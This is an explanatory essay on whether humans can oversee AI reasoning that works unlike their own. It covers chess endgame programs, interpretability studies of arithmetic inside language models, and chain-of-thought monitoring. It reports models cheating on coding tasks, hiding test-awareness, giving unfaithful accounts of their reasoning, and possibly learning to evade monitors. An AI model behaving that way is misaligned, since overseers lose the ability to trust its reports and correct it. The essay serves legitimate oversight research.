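# Can humans oversee reasoning built from cognitive strategies unlike their own?

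## What it means to oversee reasoning one cannot follow

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking its work closely enough to catch and correct its errors, in training or in use. People often check one another by following the reasoning, as when an examiner goes through a proof line by line or a senior doctor asks a junior one how she arrived at a diagnosis. This works because both parties reach their answers in roughly the same way. An AI system may instead apply thousands of rules of thumb at once and add up their results, or search through more possibilities than a person can hold in memory, and still be right more often than the person who checks it.

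A cognitive strategy is the way a person or system gets from a problem to an answer, regardless of how good the answer is. For the purposes of oversight, a strategy is non-human if a person could not carry it out, or could carry it out but not see why it works.

A faulty strategy can produce correct answers. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5 and 26/65 into 2/5. A teacher who marks only the answers will give the pupil full marks, but one who reads the working will not, and she can predict that the pupil will simplify 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

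So an overseer has to judge whether an answer is right, judge whether the reasons for it are good, and predict where the system will fail. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. Judging an answer sometimes requires no knowledge of the strategy. For example, anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. Judging the reasons requires either access to the strategy or a truthful account of it. A track record alone, such as the pupil's perfect record on three fractions, is enough for prediction only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

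### Scalable oversight

Developers train current AI systems partly by having people rate or compare outputs, then shifting the system towards whatever earns high ratings. Once the raters can no longer tell good work from bad, training favours work that merely looks good to them, including work whose errors are hard to see. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge, human or AI, evaluate a more capable system, often with help from AI. Researchers proposed these methods so that supervision could keep up as systems became more capable than their supervisors. For instance, one AI system might point out bugs in another's code to a human reviewer, or two might argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, which is called debate.

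Reviewers can need help for two reasons. An output may have properties that no person could grasp however long she studied it, or understanding it may take more time than anyone will spend. The second problem can arise when an AI agent repairs faults in a large body of software. To approve one repair, a reviewer has to understand the surrounding code, look at the tests the agent ran and make sure that the change opens no security hole. If this takes two hours and agents submit 10,000 repairs a day, a full review would occupy 2,500 people for eight hours each. In practice the reviewer gets a few minutes per repair, so she misses problems that take longer to spot, even though she could have understood any single repair with enough time.

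If overseers could understand an action but can't afford to review it, a method helps if it makes checks cheaper or faster. Speed matters too, because an agent that waits for approval does no work. But cheaper study is useless if no amount of study would make the action understandable. This distinction hardly matters in practice for extremely subtle actions, if reviewing just one would use up the project's whole budget. But developers have to spread their budget over many actions, so reviews will become unaffordable long before a single one would take all the money. A system only slightly more able than its overseers could therefore do serious harm through an action that a thorough investigation would have exposed.

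### The human window

In the 1970s, Donald Michie, a pioneer of British AI research, worried about programs that people could not understand. He used the term "human window" for the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. He studied the problem in chess endgames, which are small enough for a computer to solve completely but hard enough to challenge a master.

The endgame of king and queen against king and rook is a good example. The side with the queen wins from nearly all starting positions, but it can need 31 moves to capture the rook or give mate against the best defence. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino) describes four ways to program this endgame.

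The simplest program to run is a tablebase, a complete table of the best move in every position. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed one with about 4 million entries. The program finds the current position in the table and plays the move beside it. A person could do the same from a printed copy, although at 400 entries a page it would run to 10,000 pages. She would not learn why any of the moves is good. The table contains no ideas such as "drive the enemy king to the edge of the board", and an entry may even look wrong to a master. (When two strong players failed to win against Thompson's table in 1977, Thompson could not tell them what the key ideas of its defence were.)

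A program at the opposite extreme contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other. It tries every move, every reply to every move, and so on to the end of the game. Anyone who knows chess can understand this program and confirm that it is correct, but they cannot run it in their head. If each side had ten moves to choose from, a search twelve turns deep would cover a trillion lines of play, and human short-term memory fails after the first few turns.

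Two more programs lie between these extremes. The first compresses the table by grouping all the positions that call for the same move, finding features they share, and replacing each group with a rule to play that move when those features are present. The second shortens the search. A chess expert divides the win into stages, each with its own subgoal. Rules match each class of position to a subgoal, and the program searches only far enough to reach it. This greatly reduces the search because search trees grow exponentially. With *b* moves per turn, a search *d* turns deep covers *b*^*d* lines, while *k* stages of equal length cover only *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*). At ten moves a turn, three stages of four turns take 30,000 lines instead of a trillion.

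| Program | What it stores | Work during play | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person see why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | About 4 million positions, each with a move | One look-up | Yes | No |
| Full search | The rules of chess | The whole tree of moves and replies | No | Yes |
| Rules from positions to moves | Features and rules | A test for each feature | Yes | Only if the features make sense to a chess player |
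| Rules from positions to subgoals | Features, rules and subgoals | A short search | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row falls clearly inside the window, and even there the fit depends on how finely the play is divided into subgoals. If there are too many to keep track of, a person might understand every one and still be unable to play by them. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates Michie's idea in similar terms, as the right balance between storage and computation for a human mind.

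Van Emden and Vellino add an economic argument. Programs that use a great deal of memory or processing are expensive to run, so the cheapest tend to use a moderate amount of each, and these are the programs with humanly meaningful concepts. Competition on cost would therefore push machines towards concepts that people can share, but only where computing is scarce. They admit that even the cheapest computer on the market has room for the full table in this endgame, so cost gives a programmer no reason to avoid using the table.

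Michie wanted programs inside the window so that a human expert could monitor them while they ran, and he used a steel mill as an example of what happens otherwise. In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a mill that rolls hot slabs into thin sheet. Each set of rollers has to turn faster than the one before, and a mistake in the speeds can bring the line to a very costly stop. The computer had accurate mathematical models, but its performance disappointed the company, which then kept human operators on as supervisors who could override it. The operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control. At first they wanted to step in when the machine was doing better than they could have, and after they learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they should have.

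This is a single third-hand case without measurements, but it separates the overseer's tasks fairly well. The operators could see the steel coming out and had authority over the machine, but they had no way to tell an unfamiliar success from the beginning of a failure. In *The Creative Computer* (1984), quoted in Ireson-Paine's *The Importance of Explainability* (2024), Michie and Rory Johnston warned that unless computers fitted the human window, they would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". They wrote that this could lead to a major crisis in places such as nuclear power stations and military warning systems.

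### Compact programs that nobody can read

Size is only part of the problem, so engineers cannot solve it by compression alone. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a case that shows this. In another endgame, king and rook against king and knight, a program had to decide whether the side with the rook has a move that guarantees it can capture the knight or give mate on its next turn, whatever the other side does. Chess masters need up to half a minute for such a position and occasionally get it wrong.

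Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, spent months writing the best specialised search program he could for the problem. He also used ID3, his algorithm for learning a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. From 715 example positions described by 49 features, ID3 produced a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the handwritten program, ran five times faster, and was far smaller than a table with millions of entries.

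A chess master who looked at the tree could not understand any of it, which Michie calls "a total blackout". He did not measure comprehension, and the story concerns one master and one tree. But he adds that his laboratory in Edinburgh repeatedly saw the same thing with other chess material, and that industrial partners saw it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards. Each question in the tree was simple, so a person could have worked through the questions one at a time to the right verdict without understanding the tree, as with Thompson's table.

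Whether people can follow a piece of reasoning seems to depend on whether its intermediate steps match concepts they already have. In the 1980s, Alen Shapiro had chess experts divide a rook-against-pawn endgame into nine small sub-problems before an algorithm learned a tree for each. Because the experts chose the divisions, each tree settled a question that a chess player might ask, such as whether the white king is in check. Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* later re-examined this work and found the nine trees fairly hard to understand individually and incomprehensible when joined into a single structure, although the logic was the same. Gaines then had a different algorithm learn the whole endgame directly, as general rules with exceptions, and got a solution about as simple as the one the experts had helped to build. This is encouraging, but the claim that people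 can absorb the solution is Gaines's own judgment and was not tested on chess players.

A program does not have to copy an expert's thinking to make sense to him. In the mid-1970s a group at the University of Illinois had a computer learn rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. The learned rules misdiagnosed only one of 376 new plants. The plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had worked out his own rules in dialogue with the programmers. His were 83 per cent accurate, and after much further effort he got them to 93 per cent. Michie reports that Jacobsen then adopted the machine's rules in place of his own. According to Gaines, few others have had that experience.

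### Neural networks and the three tasks

Neural networks, the type of program behind today's leading AI systems, are difficult to place on Michie's range. A network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and applies a great many of them in parallel. Van Emden and Vellino left networks out of their comparison because they saw no clear way to convert the parallel firing of neurons into processor cycles, or the states of a brain into bytes.

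A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each fragment of a word performs around 200 billion multiplications and additions per fragment. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to produce one fragment, so she cannot execute the network as she could the table. She also doesn't understand it as she understands the search, because although each operation is simple, the weights come with no statement of what they are for. Some of what researchers have found inside language models looks like parallel heuristics, meaning many simple rules, each often right but none guaranteed to be, whose combined results give an answer that no single rule would give.

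This does not settle whether people can oversee such a system. The window applies to programs, and one task can have many programs. Michie thought researchers had to find out, for each task, whether a program inside the window existed. There may be none for some tasks that networks perform. An overseer may also need less than Michie asked for, since she does not have to carry out a strategy herself to check its results.

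How much an overseer needs to understand depends on the task. To judge answers, she has to accept right ones and reject wrong ones more reliably than she would by trusting the system, with a practical amount of time and effort per answer, and without retracing the system's steps. This is possible with a chess endgame tablebase. If it lists the number of moves to mate for each position, a short program can confirm every entry by comparing it with the entries one move away, and nobody has to understand the endgame. Answers are harder to check in ordinary chess. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who may consult a strong chess program during a game. If his intended move is a blunder, the program's best reply may be enough to show him the mistake. If his move is good and the program has found a better one, seeing that move will probably not persuade him, and he would need reasons.

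An overseer who wants to judge a network's reasons needs an account that is short enough to follow and true to what the network computed. An account can be easy to follow without being true, so being able to follow it is not enough reason to trust it. For example, somebody could write a sensible subgoal beside every move in Thompson's table, and a chess player might find them convincing even though the subgoals played no part in choosing the moves.

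Prediction is a different task, in which the overseer has to identify in advance the kinds of case where the system will go wrong, including kinds that have never come up in its record. She may manage this without a full account of the strategy if she knows enough about its weak points. The operators at Hoogovens could not do it, even with a working machine in front of them every day.

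## What interpretability research finds inside neural networks

A neural network that correctly adds 36 and 59 may have added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do at school, or it may have done something quite different. The answer alone doesn't show which method it used. Interpretability researchers work out what a network computes by examining its internal activity, which is the most direct way to test whether capable networks use strategies unlike ours.

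A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, numbers or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the information at one position. A neuron fires when this number is large. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.

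Researchers usually start by finding the components responsible for a task. They run the model on one problem, swap in the activity that one component showed on a different problem, and see how much the answer changes. Then they look at what makes the important neurons fire and propose a function for each. Anyone who studies a neuron for long enough will see some pattern in it, so a proposal is more convincing if switching the neuron off causes the errors one would expect from losing that function, and few others.

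### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used this approach on four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They gave the models short problems in all four basic operations, such as "226 − 68 =", and kept only those that a model got right. Most of their detailed results are for the Llama model with 8 billion weights, which represents any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

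To find the responsible components, the researchers replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if the swap made the original answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer.

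They then held every other component at its average activity and measured how well the chosen ones did on fresh sums. Let *N* be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score that any answer gets. The share of the model's performance that the chosen components explain is

(*N*_chosen − *N*_none) / (*N*_all − *N*_none),

where *N*_none comes from a model with all its components held at their averages. The share was 96 per cent, averaged over the four operations. This figure locates the arithmetic but doesn't identify the method, since it could have been just as high if the neurons had been adding digits and carrying.

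The evidence about the method comes from individual neurons. For each operation, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 per cent) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to get the arithmetic right, or 3,200 in total. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for different pairs of numbers, and most of the plots showed a simple pattern. Some neurons fire when one of the numbers, or the result, lies within a certain range; one, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder (for example, when the first number is even), to a pattern of digits, or to two identical numbers. Some division neurons raise the scores of a small set of possible answers.

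Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". As a simplified example of how such rules can pick out a single answer, suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even results, a third favours results ending in 8, and a fourth favours results from 140 to 165. The first two leave 16 candidates, the third cuts these to 158, 168 and 178, and the fourth leaves only 158, although no rule calculates the exact difference. In the real network, each neuron adds a little to the scores of the answers it favours, so an answer can still score highest if a few rules fail to fire.

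An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons to at least one kind of rule. It counted a match when the sums that made a neuron fire overlapped enough with the sums the rule should cover. To test these labels, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one kind. Accuracy on the sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. In a more demanding test, they used the numbers in a sum to work out which rules should matter for it, then switched off only neurons with those labels. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels. In Pythia, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

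This is good evidence that the labels describe something the model uses, but they are less helpful for predicting its mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the Llama model got right with 50 it got wrong, to test whether it had too few rules to draw on for the wrong ones. On average, it had more rules for the sums it got wrong, but they gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. So an overseer with a complete list of the rules could still have trouble predicting which sums the model will get wrong, because the outcome depends on small differences between large totals.

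The strategy is non-human in that nobody could apply 3,200 rules at once, although each rule makes sense individually. Some of its strangeness may come from how the model receives numbers. A child sees 226 as three digits and can work on them in turn, whereas Llama 3 receives it as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might use another method.

### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

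In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama models rely on some of these neurons whether a calculation is written as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. They identified the most important neurons for each format separately and found a small set common to all three formats. Disabling these shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while disabling as many random ones had little effect.

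Accuracy still varied widely between formats. The 8-billion-weight Llama model got 97 per cent of multiplications right in code, 75 per cent in symbols and 65 per cent in word problems. To find out why, Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

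The researchers conclude that the model uses the same machinery in each format but sometimes fails to activate it properly. The percentages may slightly overstate the evidence for this, because the copied neurons sit in the layers where the model forms its answer, so copying them may partly just insert the right answer. The shared neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. Only 31 per cent got exactly the same labels in all three, although the labels usually overlapped.

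A model's good performance in one format doesn't reliably predict its performance in another, even when it uses the same neurons for both. An overseer who tested this model's multiplication only in code would overestimate its accuracy on word problems by about 30 points.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Researchers at Anthropic traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Most of the field thought at the time that neurons did too many unrelated jobs to be worth labelling, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million artificial units called features, which approximately reproduces what the neurons do. Features are easier to label because few are active at a time and each often corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers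 then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and tested parts of such graphs by changing activity inside the original model.

For 36 + 59 the graph has two main pathways that run in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "add something near 57" lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92.
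- The other works out the last digit. A feature for a number that ends in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for a sum ending in 5.

The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Nothing is carried from the units to the tens.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the sum again in this longer exchange and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method because somebody was asking. Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by the way the model learned. It picked up explanations by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which describe carrying, and it picked up addition by a separate process that rewarded correct predictions. Nothing forced the two to agree. (People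 give mistaken accounts of their own thinking too.)

The model's false explanation would mislead an overseer about where to look for errors. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, but makes this mistake only in sums that involve carrying. If the model works as the graph suggests, it should get an answer wrong by ten whenever its estimate is off by more than five, whether or not the sum involves carrying. For 32 + 45, an estimate of 83 and a last digit of 5 + 2 = 7 would give 87 instead of 77. An overseer who believed the model's explanation would see no reason to test that sum, because it involves no carrying.

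A person could use the two-pathway method after a minute's instruction and would see why it works, because people also estimate sums and know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. The combination is unusual, but it lies inside Michie's human window, at least in this condensed form. The features are harder to follow in ordinary text. The one for 6 + 9 also fired on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where few people reading the output would have guessed that the model was doing a sum. The model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The year's last digit can be found by adding the 6 in the volume number to the 9 that ends the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

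### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as with hours on a clock or months in a year. Six months after August (month 8) is month 14, which wraps around to month 2, February. Nikankin and colleagues mention earlier work that found mathematical algorithms for modular addition in small networks trained only on that task. The best known of these algorithms uses trigonometry.

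To add numbers on a circle of *n* points, the network represents each number *a* by the angle θ_*a* = 2π*a*/*n*, in the form of its sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplication:

cos(θ_*a* + θ_*b*) = cos θ_*a* cos θ_*b* − sin θ_*a* sin θ_*b*

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(θ_*a* + θ_*b* − θ_*c*), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer. With months, each step is 30 degrees, so August plus six months is 14 × 30 = 420 degrees. This is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

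General-purpose language models seem to use a similar method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve shaped like the thread of a screw. A number's position around the helix gives a remainder, such as its last digit, and its distance along the helix gives its size. The models add two numbers by combining their helices in much the same way as the angles above. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations and is used for many tasks, including arithmetic with months.

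This model is a close relative of the Llama model in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics, and both descriptions may be right. Someone looking at one small piece of a circle would expect to see a neuron that fires for results with a certain remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark can model even individual neurons with their helices, while Nikankin and colleagues think that trigonometric features are only part of a messier mechanism. The disagreement matters for oversight because a helix is far easier to understand than 3,200 rules. A person with a table of sines could carry out the trigonometric method by hand and prove that it works, though she would never choose it to add 36 and 59. People can therefore understand a strategy they wouldn't use themselves if somebody finds the right description of it.

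### Board games, poems and planning

Neural networks do not always rely on collections of rules, and Othello and chess illustrate the difference. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. Work cited by Nikankin and colleagues found that a network trained to predict legal moves learned many separate heuristics for doing so. One might classify a square as legal if the neighbouring square holds an opposing disc and the square beyond it holds one of the player's own. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but they think no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to work for every possible result.

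*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, sometimes looks ahead rather than relying on pattern recognition alone, even without the search program that normally accompanies it. In some positions, the network represents the best moves for later turns and uses them to choose the present one. Disrupting its activity on the squares of those later moves impaired this choice unusually badly. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. Looking two turns ahead is shallow by the standards of chess programs, but it is a form of calculation that a grandmaster would recognise.

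Lindsey and colleagues found planning in verse as well. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, which suggests the model considered rhymes before starting the second line rather than improvising until it needed one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they planted new words at the line breaks of 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features miss some of its plans.

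Researchers found a similar result when they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model activated features for Texas and then features for Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered Sacramento. A person would take the same two steps. But the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contributed to the answer. A network can therefore reason like a person and by association in the same answer, so it seems wrong to ask which of the two it does.

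### Neurons that people can read

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. The earlier pessimism came from cases such as a neuron in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, which is why Lindsey and colleagues built their substitute.

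In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that this was largely a misreading. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.) In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the change to better tools, newer models, and seeing how a neuron's jobs are related. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final set of triggers looks arbitrary without the middle step.

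Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. His colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have since tested a single model more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. Its predictions were right 95 per cent of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, most of which has nothing to do with any particular neuron. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong firing token by token. When the neuron was switched off, the simulated activity repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could have been repaired.

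Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron seems to have two functions because it fires for both the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it adds the same word, "John", in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

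These findings make it more realistic to inspect a network directly, but the strategies found there may still be unlike human ones. For example, a neuron that fires for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 has one clear function, which would support Cammarata's view, but it is also an example of the parallel heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

### Readable parts of an unreadable whole

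An overseer with a correct one-line description of every neuron would still have an enormous amount to read. Tigges and colleagues found that their model lost little accuracy when it kept only the strongest 8 per cent or so of the neurons in use at each step. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives this as 320 neurons per layer for every token. A 1,000-token answer would involve 320,000 firings in each layer, and a person who spent a second on each would need about 89 hours for one layer.

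The problem probably gets worse as models grow. inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous author, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 38 to 22 per cent. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The report is short and its source is little known, so it deserves some caution, though it would be surprising if larger networks needed fewer neurons.

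More reading time would not solve everything, because a total can be hard to explain even when every contribution to it is clear. Imagine that a network answers 158 because 412 rules favour that answer and 409 rules of equal weight favour 168. No single rule is the reason, since removing any one of them would not change the answer, though removing four that favour 158 would. The full list of votes is a true explanation but too long to be useful. "Most of the rules favoured 158" is also true, and short, but an overseer could not use it to judge whether the rules were any good. Gaines encountered a small version of this difficulty when Shapiro's nine chess trees were joined into one.

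Sometimes a better description removes the difficulty, as the helix may do for addition, but such a description may not exist for every task, and researchers may not find it if it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their tools into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even these successes capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their graphs also leave out what determines which tokens attention heads attend to. In one example, where the model produced the opposite of "small" in French, a key step seemed to depend on this missing information.

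An alternative is to have AI read a network's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models trained to do this. One turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the rebuilding works, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activity. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked them by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

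Such a tool can alert an overseer to a problem without showing how the model reached its answer. The same may be true of any method that relies on what a model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have a limited set of internal representations they can report and use for deliberate reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Arithmetic heuristics are probably automatic, given how badly Claude 3.5 Haiku described its own addition.

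### The turn away from complete explanations

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

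Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so overseers who read only the text may miss more. Models have also taken part in real security incidents, and investigators want to know why the models acted as they did. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

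Two leading teams have thus stopped treating a full explanation as their main goal. This is some evidence that overseers should not count on having one soon, but weaker evidence that full explanations are impossible, since a team may drop a promising long-term project for more pressing work. Cammarata had also argued only two months earlier that the outlook for understanding networks was far better than he had feared.

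It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the most capable systems. The detailed findings concern single sums, board games, couplets and simple facts, mostly in models that were small or are now old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024. In most of these experiments, the model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. A model that generates thousands of tokens to solve a hard problem may combine such mechanisms in ways that no study of a single step would reveal.

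Researchers find what they can recognise, a further bias that larger studies would not remove. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their kinds of heuristic by looking for patterns that made sense to them. If a network used a strategy that no person could describe, the neurons involved would end up among the 9 per cent without a label, or the prompt among the three-quarters whose graphs gave no satisfying insight. But these unexplained cases could also be noise, or ordinary mechanisms that the tools are too crude to pick out. Interpretability research can therefore show that a network uses a strategy people can describe, as it did for 36 + 59, but it has no comparable way to show that a strategy is beyond human understanding.

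## Tests of whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Before answering a hard question, leading language models now write pages of text in which they plan, try steps, find mistakes and start again. This written reasoning, or chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary language, so an overseer could read it as a teacher reads a pupil's working. Interpretability tools might therefore seem unnecessary for these models.

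The reasoning may also reveal more than the answer does. Developers train these "reasoning models" largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasoning can therefore contain things that training has taught a model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat. Models about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to monitor a stronger one, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o could detect cheating far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only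 actions and outputs.

Overseeing a model by reading its reasoning depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the text matches the process that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, but it wrote that account after answering. Text that a model writes while it works could be more reliable, because the answer may depend on it.

### What has to pass through the text

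A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones during a pass. Attention heads can also use information from earlier positions, but only from layers below their own. Lower layers can therefore use a result computed near the top only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass.

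The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in sequence without writing. Suppose a network has 80 layers and each can perform one step. A calculation of 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, takes at least 13 passes through the network (1,000/80 = 12.5), so the model has to write down its progress at least 12 times. Korbak and colleagues compare this text to working memory. They conclude that models have to use it for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand it because models learn to write from human language.

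This limit doesn't apply to steps that don't depend on one another, because they can be done at the same time. A thousand people can count a pile of ballots far faster than one person, but they can't speed up a treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next. The work of the 3,200 arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found is more like counting ballots. It finishes within a single pass, so none of it has to appear in writing.

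Written reasoning should be most informative about long chains of dependent steps, which is how people work through hard problems on paper. It may show nothing about parallel heuristics, which people can't imitate. Many tasks probably involve both. For example, a model might write a paragraph on each of three chess moves without mentioning how it chose only those three to consider, because it made that choice in a single forward pass.

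Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring a model's written reasoning gives only partial protection. Even on a hard task, the text may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning takes place inside the network, and some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. When a model could do a task without writing out its reasoning, an overseer is relying on its tendency to write it out anyway, which may not last. The group of 41, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, still thought monitoring valuable enough to ask developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and weigh them before releasing the model.

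They also listed ways to lose it. Heavy training on outcomes might make the text drift away from readable English. Developers might reward or penalise the reasoning directly, or by accident when they train the answers, since the same weights produce both. New designs might let models reason without text, and models with information about the monitoring might learn to evade it. There is now some evidence on each of these.

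### Planted hints

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know something about how the model really reached its answer. One easy way to find out is to plant a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

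In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

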